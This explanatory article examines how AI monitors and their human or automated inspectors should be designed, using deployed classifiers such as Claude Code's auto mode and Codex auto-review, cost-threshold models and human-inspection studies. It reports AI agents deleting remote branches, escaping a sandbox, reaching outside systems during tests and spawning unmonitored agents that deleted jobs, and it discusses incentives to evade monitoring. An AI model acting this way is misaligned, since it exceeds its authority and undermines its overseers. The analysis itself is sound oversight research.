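# Incentive design for AI monitors whose flags are costly to inspect

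## What is an AI monitor, and in what sense does it have incentives?

An AI monitor is an AI system that examines the outputs of another system and flags some of them for closer inspection. The outputs can be answers to users, proposed changes to a program, or commands that an AI agent is about to run. Developers use monitors because AI systems produce far more than people have time to read. But a person, or a slower and more expensive process, still has to check what the monitor flags, and if most of it turns out to be harmless, that person may start to skim or stop looking. A monitor can also flag too little. Whether it flags too much or too little depends largely on what its makers reward. Incentive design here means choosing rewards and rules so that the monitor's flags are worth the time they take to check.

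### The three parties

The *monitored system* produces outputs. The *monitor* examines them and decides which to *flag*. A flag is a message that somebody should inspect the output. The *inspector*, a person or another process, receives the flags and may inspect the flagged outputs. The *inspection cost* is the time, money or attention this takes.

One example comes from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's machine. It originally asked users to approve commands and file changes one by one, and they grew tired and stopped reading what they approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. The classifier checks shell commands and web requests, but not file reads or edits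 inside the project folder. In one incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed matching branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them. The classifier should block that command, since the request was vague and nobody could undo the deletion.

The check has two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err toward blocking, first answers yes or no. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material, reasoning at length before it answers. When an action is blocked, the agent receives an explanation and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. The second stage therefore uses computation to inspect the first stage's flags, and the user has to give attention to whatever is left.

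### Four outcomes and a worked example

An output is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes. Flagging a harmful output is a *catch*, and flagging a harmless one is a *false alarm*. Letting a harmful output through is a *miss*, and letting a harmless one through is a *correct pass*.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 100 of them are harmful. The *base rate*, the share of outputs that are harmful, is then 1%. Suppose also that the monitor flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 5% of the harmless ones.

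| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 catches | 10 misses | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct passes | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Even with this monitor's good error rates, only 90 of the 585 flags that reach the inspector point to anything harmful, a *precision* (the share of flagged outputs that are harmful) of 15.4%. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so the monitor's small error rate on them produces far more false flags than correct ones. The 10 harmful outputs it missed are among 9,415 unflagged outputs, and an inspector who read those at random would go through about 940 to find one.

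If the monitor instead flags 20% of the harmless outputs and nothing else changes, false alarms rise to 1,980, total flags rise to 2,070, and precision falls to 4.3%. The monitor still catches 90 of the 100 harmful outputs, so anyone judging it by catch rate alone would see no difference, but the inspector has three and a half times as much to read. Whether the inspector should then ignore the flags, inspect them or stop the system depends on costs that the example does not specify.

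The four outcomes also differ in value. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, give one possible ranking for a system that attempts an answer and an auditor that may flag it: 1.0 for a correct answer with no flag, 0.5 for a caught error, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1.0 for a missed error. They intend the numbers more as an ordering than as magnitudes. A caught error ranks below an unflagged correct answer because the error still happened and somebody had to deal with it.

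### What developers have published about deployed monitors

For auto mode, Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions (roughly 850), and adding the second stage cut that to 0.4% (roughly 40). However, on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user authorised, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. That 17% is only about nine cases, so the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower.

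Those two rates are not enough to calculate precision, the share of blocks that are right, because precision also depends on how often actions are harmful. Anthropic has not published that base rate for this traffic. If one action in 100 were harmful, about two thirds of the blocks would be right. The share would fall to about 17% at one in 1,000 and about 2% at one in 10,000. These base rates are illustrative guesses, but they show that most blocks could be wrong even with an error rate of 0.4%.

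Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. In the study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, or 89%. At Gusto, a company that uses the product, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. That figure could be the same if most of the blocks were mistaken, so it can't confirm Anthropic's inference that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks.

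OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the machine, and a separate reviewing agent rules on any action that would cross the boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review the other 720. Instead, the reviewing agent handled them, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer way on its own, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

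It is harder to say how many of those denials were correct. To test usability, Trębacz and colleagues ran the reviewer on requests that users had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the users were right, the other 0.9% were false alarms. But Trębacz and colleagues worry that users approve commands without understanding them, in which case some of these may have been correct denials. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks by planted instructions, though those cases were synthetic because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous ones to measure.

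The closest published figure to a precision comes from OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which reads a proposed change to a program (a "pull request") and comments on possible bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that it comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and that 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. For code written by people, 53% of comments lead to a change. These rates are only a proxy for precision, because an author may make a trivial change to get rid of a comment, or wrongly dismiss a good one. Still, a rate near one half is far above the 15.4% in the worked example, and Trębacz and colleagues achieved it by deliberately letting the reviewer miss some bugs to keep its comments worth reading.

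Other monitors watch a whole session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that OpenAI added after an internal model built for long tasks found ways around its sandbox. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who checks it and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less, but does not report the number of alarms.

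Some monitoring happens long after the fact, and base rates can then be tiny. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models had reached real outside systems during security tests. The search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. Anthropic reports that the search found the four incidents it already knew of and nothing else as severe. No human inspector would accept a precision of four incidents in 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and the design works only because a model did the inspecting.

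A monitor's miss rate also excludes harm in activity the monitor never read, because it had no chance to flag it. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an earlier review of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents but overlooked a separate batch of affected transcripts. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own disclosures, describes another case. An employee's agent started further agents outside the reach of automated monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff learned of the deletion from the missing jobs.

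### What "incentive" means for a trained model

Agarwal and colleagues say a model has an incentive toward a behaviour only when the training signal, through a small adjustment to the current model, makes that behaviour more likely. In this sense, a monitor can have an incentive without wanting anything, reasoning about reward, or containing any representation of reward.

In reinforcement learning, the most relevant kind of training here, the model responds, a scoring rule assigns the response a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For example, a hypothetical rule might give a monitor 1 point for a catch, subtract 0.1 for a false alarm, and give nothing when there is no flag. If an output has probability *p* of being harmful, flagging it scores *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Training under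 this rule pushes the monitor toward flagging every output above that threshold. If the penalty for a false alarm were 1 point instead, the threshold would be 50%. Even if the monitor could tell harmful from harmless outputs equally well in both cases, the inspector's workload would be very different.

The monitored system has incentives in the same sense. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that when it put a new classifier into some of its training environments in August 2026, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade monitoring. The concern is presumably that if training penalises only the bad behaviour a monitor detects, it also favours bad behaviour the monitor misses.

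Read strictly, the operational definition covers training but not written instructions, and auto mode's classifier runs on a general-purpose model with a long set of them. But Anthropic tuned the classifier's first stage against a test set to catch as much as possible. It also tried rewording the instructions to reduce the remaining misses, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Developers who keep the wording that scores best are selecting behaviour by its score, much as a training algorithm does. It seems reasonable to count that as an incentive too, one that works through the developer's choices.

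### Where a monitor's incentives come from

A monitor's incentives come most directly from its training reward, and a reward suited to one job can make the monitor worse at another. Trębacz and colleagues note that when a model checks code in order to train another model, false alarms matter little and the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible. For a reviewer that writes to human programmers, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every mistake. They therefore train the deployed reviewer as a separate task, and warn that a single verifier used for both jobs risks failing at both.

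Competition between makers is another source of a monitor's incentives. Ball, Bono and colleagues (2022), in *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers*, model a filter that decides which items reach a consumer, who then spends effort examining them. In one version the filter's objective counts only correct final decisions and ignores the consumer's effort, which they suggest may happen when platforms compete on performance benchmarks. AI developers publish such comparisons. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempted attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model under Auto-review. The comparison gives no false-alarm rate for either product, so a maker that wanted to win it would have reason to block more. Customers can create the opposite pressure, as when OpenAI favoured precision in its code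 reviewer because programmers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. Competition therefore makes a monitor flag too much only where buyers see the catch rate but don't notice the interruptions.

Developers may also be blamed more for misses than for false alarms. After Anthropic disclosed the first three security incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent a letter pressing the company on whether it could now affirm that there were no others, which is a question about misses. False alarms rarely prompt such letters, because each one takes only a few minutes from people who mostly don't complain in public. One letter is thin evidence for a general pattern, but a developer that expects to be blamed for every miss and for no false alarm has an obvious reason to set its monitors to flag freely.

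### Equilibrium and commitment

How well a monitor's flags serve the inspector depends on how the inspector responds to them, and the inspector's best response depends on how the monitor flags. Game theory analyzes such situations by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no party gains by deviating alone. Suppose the monitor in the worked example flags all 10,000 outputs. A flag then carries no information, and if a 1% chance of harm doesn't justify inspection, the inspector does best to ignore every flag. A monitor whose reward depends on what the inspector finds then gains nothing by flagging more carefully. This is an equilibrium because neither gains by changing alone, though both might be better off if they changed together.

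For trained models, an equilibrium is a point where the training signal no longer shifts either side's behaviour. Training may never reach one. The basic game that Agarwal and colleagues analyse has no equilibrium in which each side always does the same thing. It does have one in which both sides act at random with particular probabilities, but training generally does not settle into it.

*Commitment* is the power to fix a rule in advance and follow it even when breaking it would be better for you. Suppose the inspector promises to read one in every hundred unflagged outputs, to give the monitor a reason not to miss harmful ones. In the worked example that means reading about 94 outputs, and nine times in ten all of them will be harmless. The inspector will therefore be tempted to skip the reading, and if everybody expects that, the promise won't change anyone's behaviour. In Ball and colleagues'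 model, the filter cannot commit, because it and the consumer choose their strategies at the same time, without observing each other. They find that when the filter disregards the consumer's effort, this lack of commitment can make the filter useless.

Software can enforce some commitments. Claude Code is programmed to stop after the third block in a row, even if the engineer would rather it continued, but it can't make the engineer read the blocked command before approving it.

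## When is it worth inspecting what a monitor has flagged?

A person who receives a flag can let the output through unread, stop it unread, or inspect it before deciding. The best choice depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Inspection is worthwhile only when the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls in a middle range. If precision is lower, it is better to let flagged outputs through unread, and if it is higher, to stop them unread.

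### A fixed cost per inspection

The simplest case is one in which inspecting an output costs a fixed amount *k* and always reveals whether the output is harmful. Letting a harmful output through costs *L*, stopping a harmless one costs *c*, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the monitor's precision is *p*, a flag costs the inspector on average:

- *pL* if the inspector ignores it
- (1 − *p*)*c* if the inspector obeys it unread
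- *k* if the inspector reads it and then decides

Inspecting beats ignoring when *k* < *pL*, and it beats obeying when *k* < (1 − *p*)*c*. Rearranging both conditions shows that inspection pays only when

*k*/*L* < *p* < 1 − *k*/*c*

In an invented example with *L* = 100, *c* = 20 and *k* = 5, flags are worth inspecting when the monitor's precision is between 5% and 75%. The first monitor in the 10,000-output example had a precision of 15.4%, which is within this range. Inspecting its 585 flags costs 2,925, while ignoring them would cost 9,000 by letting 90 harmful outputs through, and stopping them all without inspection would cost 9,900. The noisier monitor flags the same 90 harmful outputs, but its extra false alarms lower its precision to 4.3%, which is below the range. Inspecting its 2,070 flags would cost 10,350, more than the 9,000 lost by ignoring them.

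The range can also disappear if *k* is too high. Someone who couldn't inspect flagged outputs would stop them when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*c*, which here means a precision above 16.7%. At exactly 16.7%, stopping an output and letting it through have the same expected cost, 16.7, and inspection is worth the most. If *k* were higher than 16.7, no flag would be worth inspecting at any precision.

The same thing happens if stopping an output does little harm. In Claude Code's auto mode, a mistaken block often does little harm because the agent can look for another route. If *c* were 1 in the example above, an inspection with a cost of 5 would never be worthwhile, and the best rule would be to obey every flag with a precision above about 1%. So it can make sense to block first and involve the user only after repeated blocks, even if most of the blocks are wrong.

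Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two probability thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced. Below the first, the doctor rules the disease out without testing, and above the second, the doctor treats without testing. The reason, as *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains, is that a test helps only if its result could change the decision. If a patient very probably has tuberculosis, treatment may still be the better choice after a negative result. The medical thresholds follow from the test's errors and exist even if the test is free, whereas the inspection in the rule above makes no errors and its limits come entirely from the cost of inspecting.

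Real inspections have both problems. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns data that software reads from financial documents, includes a probability *r* that an item is still wrong after a person has reviewed it. In the notation used here, reviewing an item is then better than accepting it only if *p* exceeds *k*/*L* + *r*. This gives only the lower end of the range, because it leaves out the option of rejecting an item unread.

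Inspection errors can move the upper end of the range much further than the lower end. Suppose the inspector misses one in five of the harmful outputs they read but never stops a harmless one. With the invented costs, the lower end rises only from 5% to 6.25%, but the upper end falls from 75% to 37.5%. The upper end falls because inspecting a flagged output now sometimes lets harm through, at a cost of 100 each time, while stopping the output unread never does.

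### When there isn't time for every flag

So far we have assumed that the inspector has time to read every flag worth reading. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that reviewers can keep up only if the number of outputs that need review, multiplied by the time each one takes, doesn't exceed their available time. Otherwise some outputs go unreviewed, or reviewers look less carefully at each one, as patent examiners do when a promotion cuts their hours per application.

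When time is short, reading one flag means not reading another, which raises the effective cost of inspection. Suppose the first monitor sends its 585 flags to an inspector who has time for only 300. Each inspection costs 5 and avoids an expected loss of 15.4, a net saving of 10.4. Reading a flag from another source therefore costs the usual 5 plus the forgone 10.4, or 15.4 in total. This narrows the range of precision at which inspection is worthwhile from 5–75% to about 15–23%. Flags that are 10% precise are no longer worth reading. Neither are flags that are 60% precise, but the inspector should obey those unread, since the mistaken stops cost only 8 per flag on average.

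If the monitor attaches a probability of harm to each output, the inspector can also choose which flags to read first. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies a classifier with two cutoffs. Software decides the cases below the lower cutoff and above the upper one, and a person reviews those in between, up to a fixed budget. When both kinds of error are equally bad, reviewing a case whose probability of harm is *p* is worth the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, so the reviewer should start with the cases closest to 50%.

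With unequal costs, the corresponding value is the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*c*. In the invented example it peaks when *p* is 16.7%, so a busy inspector should start with outputs that have about a one-in-six chance of being harmful, rather than those where the monitor's confidence is highest. This assumes the monitor's probabilities are accurate. Muric and Minton make the same assumption, and also assume that the human reviewer is never wrong.

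The risk of error at which inspection becomes worthwhile also depends on the workload. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI-written drafts while other work waits. The reviewer checks a draft only if its risk of error exceeds θ/(κ*K*), where *K* is the loss from an error that escapes, κ measures how quickly reviewing reduces the risk, and θ is the value of a unit of the reviewer's time. This threshold has the same form as *k*/*L*, with θ/κ in place of *k*. But θ depends on the queue, because time spent on one draft delays everything behind it, and the delay matters more when the team is busy.

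In one numerical example, risky drafts become more common while everything else stays the same. The extra reviewing lengthens the queue, θ roughly triples, and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. A reviewer who would previously have checked a draft with a one-in-four chance of containing an error now lets it through unchecked. If the same is true of flags, a surge of harmful outputs could lead an inspector to ignore flags they would have read on a quiet day, and this would be the best use of their time.

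### Choosing how closely to look

An inspector can glance at a flagged command, read it properly, or spend an hour working out what it would do, but a model with a fixed inspection cost treats inspection as all or nothing. In models of *rational inattention*, the inspector chooses how much to learn, and the cost is proportional to the uncertainty removed.

These models measure uncertainty by *entropy*. For a flag with precision *p*, the entropy is

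*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero when the inspector is certain either way and highest, at 0.69, when *p* is 50%. Looking at the output changes the inspector's belief about whether it is harmful, and the new belief (the *posterior*) usually has lower entropy. *Mutual information* is the entropy before looking minus the average entropy afterwards. An inspection costs λ times the mutual information. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) defines λ as the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information. If λ is zero, the inspector learns for certain whether the output is harmful, but if it is positive, the inspector may stop while some doubt remains.

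Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* offers one justification for this form of attention cost. If someone learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each cost the same, the total cost is proportional to the expected number of questions, which entropy measures. The paper also points out that a person with a fixed amount of attention behaves, in any one decision, as if each unit of attention had a constant cost. In that case λ is the value of having slightly more attention, so a tight budget raises the effective λ just as it raises the effective *k*.

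### The thresholds q_L and q_H

In Ball and colleagues' filter model, the consumer pays this cost to examine each forwarded item as closely as they like, and then accepts or ignores it. Accepting a legitimate item earns *b*, and ignoring one costs *c*₁. Accepting a malicious item costs *c*₂, and ignoring one has a payoff of zero. Let *q* be the share of forwarded items that are malicious. The consumer examines them only if *q* lies between q_L and q_H, where

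q_H = [exp(*b*/λ) − exp(−*c*₁/λ)] / [exp(*b*/λ) − exp(−(*c*₁ + *c*₂)/λ)]

q_L = q_H × exp(−*c*₂/λ)

If *q* is at or below q_L, the consumer accepts everything without examining it, and if *q* is above q_H, the consumer ignores everything.

The formulas follow from what the consumer believes after inspecting an item. The consumer can only accept or ignore the item, so they need only two posteriors, one leading to each action. Telling apart two beliefs that lead to the same action would waste effort. Let *y* be the probability that an item is malicious when the consumer decides to accept it, and *x* the probability when they decide to ignore it.

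Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, prove a condition that the best pair of posteriors must satisfy. Take either state of the world, and divide its posterior probability by exp(payoff/λ). The result must be the same for both actions. For a malicious item the payoffs are −*c*₂ from accepting and 0 from ignoring, so

*y* = *x* · exp(−*c*₂/λ)

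For a legitimate item the payoffs are *b* and −*c*₁, so

1 − *y* = (1 − *x*) · exp((*b* + *c*₁)/λ)

Solving these two equations gives *x* = q_H and *y* = q_L, so the thresholds are the two beliefs at which the consumer stops looking and acts.

This also explains why nobody inspects when the initial belief *q* is outside the range. The two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to *q*, which is possible only if *q* lies between them. Outside the range, the consumer will take the same action every time and has no reason to inspect.

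### From a filter to a flagging monitor

An item that a filter blocks has the same outcome as one that the consumer ignores, whereas an output that a monitor doesn't flag goes ahead, as it would if the inspector let it through. Forwarding therefore corresponds to flagging, but the labels of the two states and of the two final actions have to be swapped within each pair. The translation below adapts Ball and colleagues' model and does not appear in their paper.

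| Filter model | Flagging monitor |
|---|---|
| Item blocked | Output passed without review |
| Item forwarded | Output flagged |
| Legitimate item | Harmful output |
| Malicious item | Harmless output |
| Consumer accepts the item | Inspector stops the output |
| Consumer ignores the item | Inspector lets the output through |
| *b*, gain from accepting a legitimate item | Gain from stopping a harmful output |
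| *c*₁, cost of losing a legitimate item | Cost of letting a harmful output through |
| *c*₂, cost of accepting a malicious item | Cost of stopping a harmless output |
| *q*, malicious share of forwarded items | False alarms as a share of flags, or 1 − precision |
| Examine if *q* is between q_L and q_H | Examine if precision is between 1 − q_H and 1 − q_L |

Legitimate items correspond to harmful outputs because both have to reach the second party. A consumer loses something when the filter blocks a legitimate email, and an inspector loses something when the monitor fails to flag a harmful output. The four payoffs stay in the same positions, so the mathematics doesn't change. The earlier *L* corresponds to *b* + *c*₁, the full difference in payoff between stopping a harmful output and letting it through, and the earlier *c* corresponds to *c*₂.

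### An example with two attention costs

As another invented example, suppose that stopping a harmful output gains 1, letting one through loses 1, and stopping a harmless output loses 2. With λ = 1, q_H is 0.88 and q_L is 0.12, so the inspector examines flags when precision is between 12% and 88%. With λ = 2, the range narrows to between 27% and 73%. In both cases, the inspector ignores flags when precision is below the range and stops flagged outputs without inspecting them when it is above.

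If λ rose from 1 to 2, the inspector would therefore stop checking flags from a monitor with 20% precision, even though the monitor had not changed. Conversely, a developer who makes flags easier to check may get them inspected without making them more accurate. Ball and colleagues recommend such interventions, for example training, alongside improvements to the filter.

An inspector who checks a flagged output may still let a harmful one through. Caplin and Dean show that the inspector's two possible posteriors stay the same as long as the initial belief lies between them, and only the frequency of each one changes. With λ = 1, the inspector stops an output when the probability that it is harmful reaches 88%, and lets it through when that probability falls to 12%. If the monitor's precision is 50%, the inspector stops half of the flagged outputs and catches 88% of the harmful ones among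 them. If its precision is 20%, the inspector stops only 11% of the flagged outputs and catches 47% of the harmful ones, so more than half of the harmful outputs that the monitor correctly flagged go through even after inspection.

Inspecting every flag until its correctness is certain would catch all mistakes, but it wouldn't be worth the attention. At a precision of 50%, reaching certainty would cost 0.69 per flag. Stopping at 88% certainty costs 0.57, made up of 0.33 in attention and 0.24 in expected mistakes.

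The main practical difference between the two models is how inspection changes with precision. With a fixed cost and perfect inspection, an inspector goes from reading nothing to catching every flagged harm as soon as precision passes *k*/*L*. Under rational inattention, the inspector pays very little attention near the edges of the range where inspection is worthwhile and more toward the middle. A developer who records only whether people open the flags could easily miss this change in attention. The rational-inattention range also never closes completely. With λ = 10 it still runs from 45% to 55%, because a glance takes very little effort and can settle the matter when an inspector is almost undecided.

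### How much depends on the form of the cost

The middle range doesn't depend on measuring attention by entropy. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) uses a cruder model in which a receiver can choose the probability of seeing a message but not what to learn. Receivers who are already fairly sure what to do gain the least from seeing it. When the cost of effort rises in proportion to that probability, receivers in an intermediate range pay full attention and those outside it pay none. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2022) studies wider classes of attention cost that include the entropy cost. The argument from two posteriors needs only a cost equal to the average fall in some measure of uncertainty, so it should apply to many of these costs.

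The exact thresholds are less certain. When Caplin and Dean asked people to judge the number of red balls in a display, their subjects responded less to changes in the stakes than the entropy cost implies. It therefore seems safer to rely on the existence of a range than on figures such as 12% and 88%.

The rules also take precision as given, although the monitor determines it by choosing what to flag, and they assume that the inspector knows it. The second assumption is demanding because an inspector usually learns a monitor's precision by reading its flags, and stops reading them when precision is below the range. If a developer raised the noisier monitor's precision from 4.3% to 15.4%, its flags would become worth inspecting, but an inspector who had already stopped reading them would have no way to notice.

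## How do people inspect flags in practice?

The inspector in the models above knows the monitor's precision and looks at each flag as closely as is worthwhile. Experiments show that real people partly behave this way. They miss a larger share of harmful items when those items are rare, and they spend less time on a case when a machine's confidence in its answer appears high. But people's minds also wander, and they overrule machines that they know are nearly always right, and the models account for neither.

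### Searching for rare targets

Psychologists have long studied a task much like inspecting flags, in which people search a series of images and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. They call the share of images with a target its *prevalence*. For an inspector who reads only flagged outputs, prevalence is the monitor's precision.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their observers missed 7% of targets at a prevalence of 50%, and 30% at a prevalence of 1%. Later experiments found this *low-prevalence effect* in many kinds of search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when prevalence is 10% or lower. *Graded prioritisation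 of targets in search* reports that when people look for several targets at once, the more common a target is, the better they perform on it.

Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners, whose targets are very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Radiologists miss up to 30% of targets and baggage screeners up to 95%, but rarity may not explain all of these misses, because tumours and hidden weapons can also be hard to see.

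Misses like these make flags less worth inspecting. In the earlier invented example, an inspection cost 5 and a harmful output that got through cost 100. At 10% precision, a perfect inspection saves 5 on average compared with ignoring the flag. If the inspector misses 40% of the harmful outputs they read, an inspection saves only 1 on average.

A higher miss rate can be reasonable when targets are rare. In 1,000 images, Wolfe and colleagues' observers would miss 35 targets at 50% prevalence but only 3 at 1%, so there is less to gain from searching each image thoroughly. Rational inattention predicts that the miss rate will rise as targets become rarer, but the size of the observed rise doesn't fit. At 50% prevalence, an observer who answered "no target" was wrong at least 6.5% of the time (35 misses against at most 500 correct answers). If further looking stopped being worthwhile at that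 error rate, the entropy model implies that the same observer shouldn't look at all when only 1% of images contain a target, and should therefore miss every target, whereas the actual observers found 70%.

This calculation assumes that the stakes and the effort of looking stayed the same, and that every miss came from a decision to stop looking. Some misses were probably slips, and people in a laboratory may search because someone asked them to. Still, the calculation suggests that people keep inspecting, although badly, at levels of precision where the entropy model predicts they would give up.

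Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not raise detection, so answering too fast does not fully explain the misses. Having two people search together did not raise it either. The only remedy that did was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but this also raised false alarms.

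### Security alerts

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, work with far lower precision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts had any link to a real attack. An analyst there would have to read about 10,000 alerts to find one that did.

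Whether it is worth reading alerts when only one in 10,000 is a real attack depends on the cost of a missed attack. Ndichu and colleagues quote an IBM estimate of $4.88 million for the average data breach. If every overlooked attack led to such a breach, and reading the alert would have prevented it, each alert would be worth up to $488 of an analyst's time. If only one overlooked attack in 100 did so, the figure would be $4.88, or perhaps a few minutes' work. So a precision of 0.01% doesn't by itself make it rational to ignore alerts, though a team with too few analysts may still have to ignore many of them.

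According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. An attacker who knows this can hide an attack among the alerts they skip. But a sensible inspector with too little time would also suppress a class of nearly worthless alerts or start with the most serious ones.

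The term "alert fatigue" can hide this difference. Ndichu and colleagues define it by three measures: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Any one of these counts as fatigue if it exceeds what the centre tolerates. An analyst who skips alerts because they aren't worth reading could therefore count as fatigued without being tired. Only the third measure captures tiredness, and the evidence they cite for it is analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports. Only a few of the 87 main studies in their survey tested anything in a working centre.

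The earlier figures on OpenAI's automated code reviewer similarly don't show whether programmers read the comments they didn't act on.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

A field experiment can control how accurate the machine is. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from real people whose mathematics test scores he had. He paid each recruiter's usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

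He randomly assigned the recruiters to get no advice, or advice from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or all of the time. He told them what accuracy to expect and let them practise with feedback on the first 12 applications. The results below cover the other 32 applications and include only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The results for each AI combine the average without advice with his estimate of that AI's effect.

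| Accuracy of the advice | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs relied on it too much and did worse as a result. But the difference in correct decisions is only about one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference is clearer only on a scale that also counts the recruiters' confidence in each decision (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

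It also isn't clear that good advice made the recruiters less attentive. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no advice. Those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer, perhaps because they had to work out whether to believe it.

The larger loss came from overruling good advice. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. The estimates imply that when they overruled it, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one about seven times in ten. Even when Dell'Acqua told recruiters that the AI was right in more than 99% of cases, they rejected 15% of its recommendations. Recruiters with more hiring experience gained 11 percentage points from this perfect advice, compared with 17 for the others.

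The models in the previous section can't explain this, since they would have the recruiters follow such advice unread.

### When to automate and when to assist

If people overrule a machine that is usually right, it may be better not to ask for their judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in an online fact-checking experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of another $20 that rose with their accuracy. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so that about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true, and participants knew this.

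Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI (73.3%). When the AI's estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than chance. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. This fits the earlier prediction that inspectors look hardest when they are least sure. But a rational inspector who can see the AI's estimate should never do worse than the AI, because they can always copy the estimate.

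In the second stage, new participants worked under several arrangements. The percentages below are for the whole system, including any statements the AI decided alone.

| Who decides | AI's estimate hidden | AI's estimate shown |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every statement | 68.9% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | 74.7% | 74.9% |

The AI's estimate helped when people decided every statement, because it was most informative on the statements where the AI was confident. When the AI decided those statements itself, showing people its estimate for the rest made no detectable difference. Letting the AI decide those statements also cut the time people spent by more than half.

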